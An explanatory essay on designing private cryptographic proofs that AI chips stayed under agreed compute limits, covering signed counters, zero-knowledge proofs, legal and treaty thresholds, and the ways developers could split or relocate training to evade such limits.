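# What a private proof of limited AI compute should state

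## What does a private proof of limited compute assert?

A private proof of limited compute shows cryptographically that a set of AI chips did no more than an agreed amount of work, without revealing what that work was. AI governance researchers study the idea because current rules on large AI models rely on developers' own reports, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), and rival states would be unlikely to accept that in a treaty. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a developer may want to show which chips it used and for how long, and a cloud provider may want to show that nobody used its chips for an unreported large training run, both without revealing private data.

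A developer with 2,000 AI chips might want to show a rival state that it trained nothing large in March without revealing anything else, such as what the chips ran, on which days, or how busy they were. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that states fear other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. The developer is the prover and the rival state is the verifier, terms that Shavit (2023) used in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for checking rules on AI training.

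Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of that arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, and Shavit treats that total as an indicator of what the model can do. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, a figure that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues take from Meta's report.

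Suppose each of the 2,000 chips can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. March has about 2.68 million seconds, so the whole fleet could perform at most 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP that month. (This calculation and the others on the March example are illustrations, not published results.) If the two states agree on a limit of 10^24 FLOP for the month, the developer has to prove the statement "these 2,000 chips performed at most 10^24 FLOP in March."

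### From chip readings to a proof

The proof needs three ingredients.

A signed counter is a usage reading that the chip, or a security module attached to it, signs with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the chip's owner cannot alter the reading without invalidating the signature. Simpler counters already exist. Intel (2022) documents one for its Xeon server processors that measures the total time the processor has been powered up, but not the FLOP it has performed. The total only increases, and the hardware can sign measurements of it on request.

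A commitment is a cryptographic seal that hides a value and prevents whoever made the seal from later opening it to show a different value.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A prover who has no data satisfying the statement has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.

The closest worked-out protocol comes from electricity billing. Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, wanted a household to pay a correct bill without letting the utility see half-hourly readings, which can give away mealtimes, working hours and even prayer. The meter certifies its readings, the household computes the bill on its own device, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the bill follows from the readings and the tariff. With a limit in place of the bill, the same machinery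 serves the March case:

1. Every hour, each chip's security module signs a reading that holds a serial number and the FLOP performed in that hour. March has 744 hours, so the fleet produces 1,488,000 readings.
2. The developer commits to the FLOP figure in each reading and proves, in zero knowledge, that a chip on the agreed list signed the sealed figure. It leaves the serial numbers visible.
3. The verifier combines all the commitments into a single commitment to their sum.
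4. The developer proves that the sealed sum is at most 10^24.

Step 3 works because the verifier can add some commitments without opening them. In a common scheme, the commitment to a value *x* is g^x · h^r, where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is a random number that the developer keeps secret. Multiplying two such commitments adds their exponents, which gives a commitment to x₁ + x₂ with randomness r₁ + r₂. Suppose three chips have readings of 3, 5 and 4, and the limit is 15. The verifier multiplies the three commitments to get a commitment to 12, without seeing the total or the individual readings.

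For step 4, the developer has to show that 15 minus the sealed sum is not negative. Rial and Danezis do this with an older technique that relies on writing integers as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) introduced much shorter proofs that a sealed value lies in a given range. According to Stanford University's page on the method, it cut the proof used in confidential cryptocurrency payments, which hide the amount paid, from over 10 kilobytes to under one.

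The proof needs the signatures in step 1 because without them the developer could commit to a million invented numbers and correctly prove that they have a small sum. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies claims whose truth depends on answers from outside the computation, such as the result of a laboratory test. It proves that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such claims, but that one can if the outside source signs its answers. This requires trusting the signer to sign only genuine answers and guard the key.

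The developer might also leave out its busiest hours. Rial and Danezis saw the same problem with meters. Their scheme fails if the utility does not know how many readings to expect, so they propose that the meter sign the count at the end of the period. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly suggests that AI chips could securely store the number of certificates they have issued. A chip therefore has to sign a reading of zero when it is idle.

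Trusted hardware could also do the adding. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small processor that sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and issues signed "receipts" for the chip's work. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, the processors could merge their receipts into one for X + Y + Z, and then turn that into a claim stating only that the result took less than L. The verifier has to trust the hardware for the sum as well as the readings, and somebody still has to write the claim, whichever method is used.

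### A true sentence and a forbidden model

The cryptography guarantees only the statement in the proof, which may not achieve the parties' purpose. Suppose the treaty aims to prevent anyone from training a model with more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could use 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP on the same model in each of March, April and May. It would then have a model trained with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and three valid proofs that it kept to the monthly limit. It could also leave its 2,000 chips idle and train the model on rented chips that are not on the list. In both cases the counters would be accurate and the proofs valid, but the statement covers only each month's use of the listed chips.

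Stronger enforcement does not solve this problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that stop working once they reach a FLOP cap, but still lists task splitting as a way to evade the cap.

A version of this problem has already arisen in finance. Cryptocurrency exchanges began to publish "proof of reserve" reports, which show that an exchange holds certain assets. Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, warned investors about these reports in *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023). Such a report can be accurate about the assets but leave out what the exchange owes. It also doesn't address whether the exchange borrowed the assets to look solvent, a point that CoinDesk quotes in *Crypto Sector’s Reserve Reports Can’t Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog* (2023). The reports therefore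 don't establish whether customers could get their money back, which is what customers wanted to know.

### The general form

Nearly every limit that the parties might choose is a version of one inequality:

**Σ x(i, t) ≤ T, summed over all chips *i* in S and all times *t* in W.**

Here x(i, t) is the reading of chip *i* for the interval *t*, S is the covered set (the list of chips whose use counts), W is the period, and T is the limit. A statement is the inequality with every symbol filled in. In the March example, S contains 2,000 chips, W is the calendar month, and T is 10^24 FLOP. Even with these values filled in, four things are still open to argument.

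The parties must decide **what x measures**. A meter of powered-up time like Intel's would give the same total for a chip that trained all month and one that was switched on but idle. FLOP are a closer measure of the computation done, but the parties would still have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, and whether to count the calculations that training software often repeats to save memory.

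**Which chips are in S** matters just as much. The sum covers only the listed chips, so a developer can easily satisfy the statement by using an unlisted data centre for the rest of its computation. The parties could also define S as a single chip and repeat the statement for each of 2,000 chips, with a limit of 5 × 10^20 FLOP per chip. The fleet's total still could not exceed 10^24 FLOP, but the developer could no longer go over the limit on some chips by using others less.

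The claim also depends on **how the time window W moves**. A limit on each calendar month puts 31 March and 1 April under different budgets, so a run that continues past midnight draws on both. A limit on every 31-day period, whenever it starts, avoids this split, but the proof must then show that many inequalities hold instead of one.

The last thing to specify is **whether the sum covers all work or only one run or model**. The March statement counts all work, including answering customers' questions with a finished model, so a busy but harmless company could exceed the limit without training anything. Laws tend to count differently. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold on a model's cumulative training compute, regardless of when or on which chips the training ran. A plain counter can't supply that number because it doesn't record which model each operation served. To tie operations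 to a model, the prover needs further evidence, such as the receipts of Petrie and colleagues, which accompany each intermediate result of the training, or a proof about the steps of the run.

### Two tests for any wording

The first test of a statement's wording is how large a forbidden run a determined evader could finish while every proof it hands over stays true. Shavit models the prover as a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. That is the right opponent to assume here. It reads the statement closely, has money and patience, and can rent chips and rearrange its schedule, but it cannot forge a signature.

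The second test is the side disclosure, which is whatever the verifier learns beyond the fact that the limit was kept. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but the statement itself can reveal a good deal. In the electricity protocol, the utility learns the total bill and the number of readings. A proof of a limit hides the total but not the number of readings, and the rival state learns from the list of chips how many the developer owns. T also reveals information. The fleet could have performed 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP in March, so a proof that it stayed below 10^24 shows that the chips averaged less than 19% of their top speed. A developer might well regard that as a commercial or military secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* calls the general problem a transparency-security tradeoff, and considers it most acute where basic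 facts such as location or computing capacity could leak other strategic information.

A verifier could even word the statement to spy on the prover. OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014) gives a trivial example from metering, a "sum" that multiplies one period's reading by one and all the others by zero, which is just that period's reading. The equivalent for chips is a statement with one chip in S, one hour in W and a very low T, which shows whether that chip was idle during that hour.

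The tests often conflict. If T is raised to 5.4 × 10^24, the March proof reveals nothing about how busy the chips were, because they could not have done more than that. For the same reason, the limit forbids nothing the chips could have done.

### Two working assumptions

Everything that follows assumes that **the counters are honest**: each chip on the list counts correctly, signs what it counted and keeps its key safe. This is a large assumption. In the design of Petrie and colleagues, tampering with the enclosure wipes the signing key, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a wide range of expert estimates for hardware checks between states. Optimists expect them to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists think they are impossible. If the pessimists are right, the scheme will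 fail however the proof is worded.

The other assumption is that **proving is fast enough to be practical**, and for a plain sum this assumption is much safer. On a single core of a 2010 server, the more general protocol of Rial and Danezis proved about 24 readings per second and verified about 11, at the higher of the two security levels they tested. At those rates, the 1,488,000 readings from March would take around 17 hours to prove and 37 hours to check, and the work divides easily among many cores. By contrast, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving the training itself, operation by operation, has a 500,000-fold overhead, which they believe a different design could reduce to a few percent.

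## Which limits would the proof have to serve, and what do they count?

Governments and researchers have put forward at least a dozen numerical limits on AI compute, and almost none resembles the March statement. Most cap the operations that go into one model, regardless of how long the training takes or which chips do it. A few cap the speed of a group of chips. A chip's counter measures neither directly, because it records the work of one chip over a period of time.

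### Limits in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, as Erben, Negele and colleagues explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Because developers above the threshold must report themselves, a proof would mainly help a developer show that it has stayed below. The Commission could still classify the model as a systemic risk, because it can also do so on its own assessment for a model trained with less compute.

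To fit this limit into the general form, the sum has to leave out everything a chip did for other purposes:

**Σ a(i, t) · x(i, t) ≤ 10^25, summed over all chips *i* and all times *t*.**

Here x(i, t) is still the chip's reading, and a(i, t) is the share of the measured work that went into the model, from 0 to 1. The covered set is every chip anywhere that worked on the model, and the period runs from the first training step to the last. Signed counters supply x but not a.

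Small developers can use a shortcut. Since a is never more than 1, the plain sum of the readings is at least as large as the sum for any one model. If all of a developer's chips together have performed fewer than 10^25 FLOP since they were first switched on, the developer can't have used them to train a model above the line. The 2,000 chips in the March example would need 58 days at top speed to reach that total. A company that serves millions of customers will pass it quickly, whatever it trains, so the plain sum can't show whether the company has trained a model above the line.

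California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) A model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train therefore crosses the threshold if its developer later uses another 10^25 on reinforcement learning, so a proof that was valid at release can become outdated even if no new model appears. Deciding which earlier models' training belongs in the total is harder.

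SB 53 also applies to a developer that has started training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. No record of past operations can show what a developer intends. A proof based on counters could show that a run had not exceeded that threshold by a certain date, and the developer would have to renew it for as long as the run continued.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

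The first American threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a number that later bills copied. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, among them. The order also set a threshold for computing speed, requiring owners to report any networked cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

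The cluster limit is much simpler: Σ p(i) ≤ 10^20, where p(i) is the top speed of chip *i* and the sum covers the chips in the cluster. It doesn't depend on a time period or on usage, so a cluster that sat idle all year would count as much as one that trained day and night. Counters don't help check this limit, because the verifier needs to know which chips there are, what type they are and how they connect. The two limits in the order are related, though. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

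### Limits in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements generally set lower limits than these laws, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* points out, and use them to forbid training rather than to require paperwork. One of the strictest is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also ban post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's main training) that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

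Scher and colleagues deliberately chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Their ban would cover existing open models such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying such agreements. Only four give numbers: the draft treaty; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes chips that stop at a FLOP cap; *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025); and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2023). Aguirre's speed limit is unusual because it applies to running a finished model, not to training one.

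| Source | Limit | What it applies to | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | One model | None |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | One model, with later modifications | None |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | One model | None |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | One cluster | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (ban), 10^22 (monitoring) | One training run | None |
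| Scher and colleagues | 10^23 FLOP (ban) | Post-training of one model | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100 equivalents | One cluster | None |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP (ban) | Training | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP (ban), 10^25 (licence) | Training | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^19 FLOP per second (ban), 10^17 (licence) | Computing speed | None |
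| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP (ban), 10^25 (licence) | One model, with the models it derives from | None |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^20 FLOP per second (ban), 10^18 (licence) | Running a model | None |
| March example | 10^24 FLOP | 2,000 listed chips | One month |

Only the invented example in the last row sets a limit over a fixed period. Monthly limits are attractive because counters can support them, but no law or treaty draft in the table sets one. Whoever writes a monthly limit into a statement has to show that meeting it every month would also keep every model below the limit in the law or treaty.

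The numbers in the second column will also change. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one catches too many older models. They also recommend reviewing it twice a year. Another option they describe is tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. In California, the Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer could verify them, so the review is a chance to argue for a definition that a proof can serve.

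If the limit falls, the developer needs a new proof, because a proof that a sealed total is at most 10^26 doesn't show whether it is also below 10^25. The developer can prove a new statement about the same total only if it has kept its sealed readings and the random numbers used to seal them.

### Choosing the unit

All the totals in the table are in operations, but the number of operations can be calculated in several ways, and the results can differ by a factor of two or more. Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model from the first section, is a good example because Meta published enough information to try each method.

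The H100 has a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so one chip can perform at most 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists 30.84 million H100-hours of training, so the **peak capacity** of those hours was 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

No training run gets near the top speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta put its utilisation, the share of top speed that went into useful training arithmetic, at 38% to 43%. Multiplying the peak capacity by that share gives a **hardware-based estimate** of 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

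A **parameter-based estimate** calculates training compute from the size of the model and its training data, not from the chips used. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a standard language model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

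The last option is to leave out operations altogether and count **chip-hours**.

| Unit | Llama 3.1 405B | What the prover has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-based estimate | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Number of weights, number of tokens, type of model |
| Hardware-based estimate | 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP | Chip-hours, type of chip, utilisation |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | Chip-hours, type of chip |
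| Peak capacity, 16-bit | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Chip-hours, type of chip, no use of faster formats |
| Peak capacity, 8-bit | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Chip-hours, type of chip |

(These are illustrative calculations from Meta's figures, not a published comparison.)

For this model, the hardware-based estimate is 10% to 25% higher than the parameter-based one. A gap of that size hardly matters for a model at a tenth of the limit, but adding 25% to a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP takes it to about 1.13 × 10^26, which is over a limit of 10^26. If a statement gives a number without naming the method, the prover can pick whichever method gives the lower result.

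Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap between them can alert the regulator to a false declaration. In principle, a developer could do this privately by sealing both numbers and proving that each is below the limit and that neither is more than, say, twice the other. The allowed gap would have to be fairly large, or honest developers would fail the check.

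Both estimates, though, depend on information that only the developer has. The developer could declare a utilisation of 25% when the true figure was 45%. The parameter-based method has a worse problem, because it works only for runs the developer declares. If the developer trained a second model in secret, nobody else would know the parameter and token counts to multiply. Chip-hours are much harder to understate, because a counter that the owner can't alter also records the hours of secret runs.

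That is the main argument for peak capacity. As long as the counters are honest, the quantities always fall in the same order:

**operations in the model ≤ operations the chips performed ≤ peak capacity of the hours they ran.**

The middle figure can exceed the first because chips also repeat calculations, restart after crashes and do other work. If the developer proves that the last figure is below the limit, the other two must be too, and the verifier doesn't have to rely on any claims about utilisation, the model or the data. Measuring the last figure also takes simpler hardware. Intel's counter of powered-up time is already close to a chip-hour meter, whereas counting operations requires a new kind of circuit or trusted software.

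This safety makes the limit stricter for honest users. A developer whose chips run at 40% of top speed can use only 40% of its allowance before the proof fails. Training Llama 3.1 405B took well under half of California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but at top speed the chips could have exceeded that threshold in the same time, so Meta could not have proved compliance this way. The problem could be even worse for companies that mostly answer customers' questions, because their chips may be nearly idle for long stretches.

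If the parties convert a limit on operations into chip-hours by assuming typical utilisation, a more efficient developer can exceed the intended limit. At top speed, 10^26 operations take about 28 million H100-hours, and at 40% utilisation they take 70 million. If the parties set the limit at 70 million, a developer that reached 60% could perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations and still produce a valid proof. The parties can reduce this excess by basing the conversion on the best utilisation anyone has achieved, but then more developers who stayed within 10^26 operations would fail.

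### The effect of number precision

Computers can store a number in more or fewer bits. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the peak capacity in the table doubles in the last row. A proof that relies on peak capacity therefore has to assume the fastest format the chip supports, unless the hardware can certify that the chip never used it. At peak capacity in that format, 10^26 operations take only 14 million H100-hours.

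Training the same model on the same data takes the same number of operations in either format, so the parameter-based estimate doesn't change. But the lower-precision format could cut chip-hours by up to half, so a limit in chip-hours, unlike a limit in FLOP, becomes looser as developers move to lower precision.

Outside estimates of real models already show this confusion. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on backslashN's post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), had guessed that Anthropic trained one of its Claude Opus models with 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, the work of about 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic released new information, he considered a quarter of that figure. He halved the number of chips, to about 25,000, and attributed the rest of the difference mostly to 16-bit arithmetic.

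None of the laws or drafts above sets a conversion rate between 8-bit and 16-bit operations. US export controls on chips use something close to one, a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second both come to about 15,800 in the measure's units. If a compute limit counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, an H100's peak capacity would be almost the same in either format. But Nesov puts Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so their weighted capacity would still be 2.2 times as high in 8-bit.

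A smaller problem is that the laws count different operations. The EU's limit counts only floating-point operations, while California's also counts integer operations, which work on whole numbers. Chips can do both, and a statement that mentions only floating-point operations would leave the integer ones uncounted, so California's wording is the better model for a proof.

### Frontier models below 10^26

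A proof tied to 10^26 operations has a more basic weakness, which is that a model can advance the frontier with less training compute than that. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outside estimates had been too high and that algorithmic progress had outpaced the growth in compute. According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the operation counts include the reinforcement learning that follows a model's main training.

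The statement "this model took at most 10^26 operations" would be true of some of the most capable models in the world. It would still establish for California that the model is not a frontier model as SB 53 defines the term. But a rival state would learn very little from it about whether the developer had one of those most capable models.

backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov was less sure. Kaplan's statement is about most models, so the largest ones may have taken more, and what counts is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov is right that measuring compute could still be worthwhile. The disclosure is strong evidence against this particular number, though, and algorithmic progress will go on weakening any fixed number that replaces it.

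Some developers would rather measure the model than the compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but on a combined scale of many benchmarks they score 127 and 149, according to Faisal. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137, so a cap on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3. Neither loss nor a benchmark score can be calculated by adding up usage across chips, so a usage counter could not support a proof about either.

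If the parties keep compute as the measure, they will probably need a lower limit, and smaller groups of chips will then matter. At top speed, 10,000 H100s take 117 days to perform 10^26 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of that size, at least if nobody is trying to hide it. In the same 117 days, 100 H100s could reach the 10^24 limit of Scher and colleagues, and they would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

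## Should the limit apply to each chip or to a group of chips?

A limit on each chip is the easiest kind to check, because the proof needs readings from only one machine. But it can't limit the size of a training run, because the developer can add more chips. If each chip may perform at most r FLOP per second, N chips working for D seconds can perform up to

**N · r · D**

FLOP, and the limit fixes only r.

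Suppose a treaty slows every AI chip to a tenth of an H100's top speed, or 10^14 FLOP per second. At full speed, 116 H100s could reach the 10^24 limit of Scher and colleagues in 100 days. At a tenth of the speed, a developer would need 1,157 chips, and each of them could come with a valid proof that it kept to its limit. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the hardware would cost $36 million instead of $3.6 million. That might deter a small group, but not a state or a large company. (These sums, and the others in this section that no source is named for, are illustrations.)

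The slower speed would also hurt people who could not break the treaty. A university laboratory with eight H100s can perform about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP in a week, less than half a percent of the limit. Under the treaty, the same job would take ten weeks. With a monthly allowance per chip, such as the 5 × 10^20 FLOP in the March example, a developer could stay under the fleet's total by running 350 chips at full speed and switching off the rest, but each of the 350 would use more than five times its allowance.

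Per-chip statements don't show how much computing the chips did together, but they are still useful for smaller claims. If a company has promised to mothball some chips or run them slowly, a reading from each chip shows directly whether it did. An inspector can check one machine on site, which helps when readings from all of a military site's chips can't leave the building. A verifier that can't handle 1.5 million readings can test a random sample of chips.

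### Drawing the boundary

If the limit applies to a group's total, each chip added to the group adds its reading to that total. To exceed the limit unnoticed, the developer has to move some of the work outside the group. If it can use k groups, each with a limit of T, it can train a model with almost k · T of compute.

A wider boundary leaves fewer groups to split a run between, but it also includes more legitimate work, so the limit T has to be higher. A country with a million H100s could perform 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in a month. If T were half of that, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use less than a thousandth of the limit. The parties therefore need a boundary that is hard to split a run across but doesn't include too much other work.

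**A building** is the easiest group to inspect, because someone can go there and count the chips, but it is a poor match for how companies train models. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were each trained in more than one data centre. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and the sites regularly combine their results. Newer methods let the copies work alone for longer, which often cuts the communication between them by a factor of about 500. Honest companies also have a reason to split a run across sites, because it is hard to find enough electricity for a very large run in one place. A limit on each building can miss such a run, so the verifier needs a list of all the sites the developer uses and a proof about their combined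 total.

A network connection seems a better boundary, because chips have to communicate to train a model together. Executive Order 14110 partly used this boundary, covering clusters whose chips were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. But a developer could have joined two halves of a cluster with a slightly slower link, and each half would have counted as a separate cluster below the reporting limit.

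The parties could instead limit the connection between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a small group of chips can't take part in a larger parallel run if it can exchange very little data with the outside, whatever its owner declares about its work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text queries took about 10 kilobytes per second and generating images took up to 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second therefore separated training from use. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method that needs little communication, and had the machines synchronise only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes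 to about 100 gigabytes, but each synchronisation still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor detected.

Four chips are far fewer than a data centre has, and the monitor was software on the developer's own machines, so the developer could have faked its reports. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that the limit doesn't stop training within a group of chips, and that it may not work for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model.

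Loading a finished model onto the chips briefly exceeds the limit, so it needs an exception, which creates another weakness. A developer could train a model in one group, use the exception to copy the half-trained weights to another, and continue training there. The groups would never need to communicate during training, and each would stay below its own total. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them first. This would prevent the workaround if the server could distinguish a finished model from a half-trained one.

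Grouping chips by **owner** suits a company that has its own data centres, because the total then covers all of them, however they are connected. The developer can get around the limit by renting chips, putting some in a shell company's name or working with another firm. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend that exporters search corporate filings for hidden links between a buyer and organisations of concern, such as those on the US government's Entity List. They consider this a useful check before a sale but not a way to monitor chips afterwards, so the verifier would also need an up-to-date register of who holds each chip. Grouping by owner works badly for cloud companies, because their totals consist mostly of their customers' work.

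**A country** is the widest boundary that one government can enforce. It covers secret partnerships between domestic firms, but not a run that continues on rented chips abroad. A national limit also depends on knowing where the chips are, but a signed reading shows only that a chip is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers.

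A signed reading must come from the real chip rather than a replica, but that chip could be in China. To check the chip's location, the verifier can have a server at a known location send it a challenge and time the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

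### Customers of several cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips, so for them the group should be all the chips that one customer uses, across all providers. Otherwise a customer can divide a run among several cloud companies and stay below the limit at each. This is called compute structuring, after structuring in banking, where someone splits a deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report to the authorities.

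*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers record how much computing each customer uses. No single job can have used more than the customer's total, so the provider can put an upper bound on a job's size without knowing what the jobs were. A provider can fairly easily notice a job split among its own data centres, but if the job is split among several providers, each sees only its own share.

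They argue that a well-chosen reporting threshold makes this kind of splitting difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used to train the largest current models, a developer of the next generation would have to split training among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one, and few companies have that many chips to rent.

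The argument holds for a large jump in compute but not for a small one, since a run of 1.5 times the threshold needs only two providers. It also assumes that the next dangerous model will be much larger than the last. That is risky, because Kaplan disclosed that some Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

A threshold far below the legal limit avoids the assumption. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) suggest that if the law applies to runs of 10^26 operations or more, providers should flag jobs of 10^24 or more. To avoid every flag, a developer would have to split a run of 10^26 operations into more than 100 jobs. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, so the developer would need many accounts with each, and identity checks should reveal that the accounts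 belong to the same customer.

Their method has two steps:

1. The provider flags a job if its total operations, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a threshold.
2. The flagged jobs of each customer are added up across all providers. Jobs that run one after another always count together, and simultaneous jobs do so if they exchange enough data.

If the sum or the combined speed is too high, the regulator inspects the customer. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help the customer, who can add fake activity but can't hide the operations that training requires. The method fails in one case they identify, when simultaneous jobs exchange almost no data.

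*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that the defence fails if customers can make training look like other work. Flagging jobs by size alone reduces this problem because providers don't have to recognise training, but regulators would have to inspect many large, harmless jobs.

A more serious gap is that the sum covers each customer separately. Two companies that secretly train a model together have separate totals, and so do two shell companies with the same hidden owner. The data passing between their jobs might reveal the connection, but Kryś and colleagues expect that to be hard to spot unless providers share information. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the intervals to hide the pattern.

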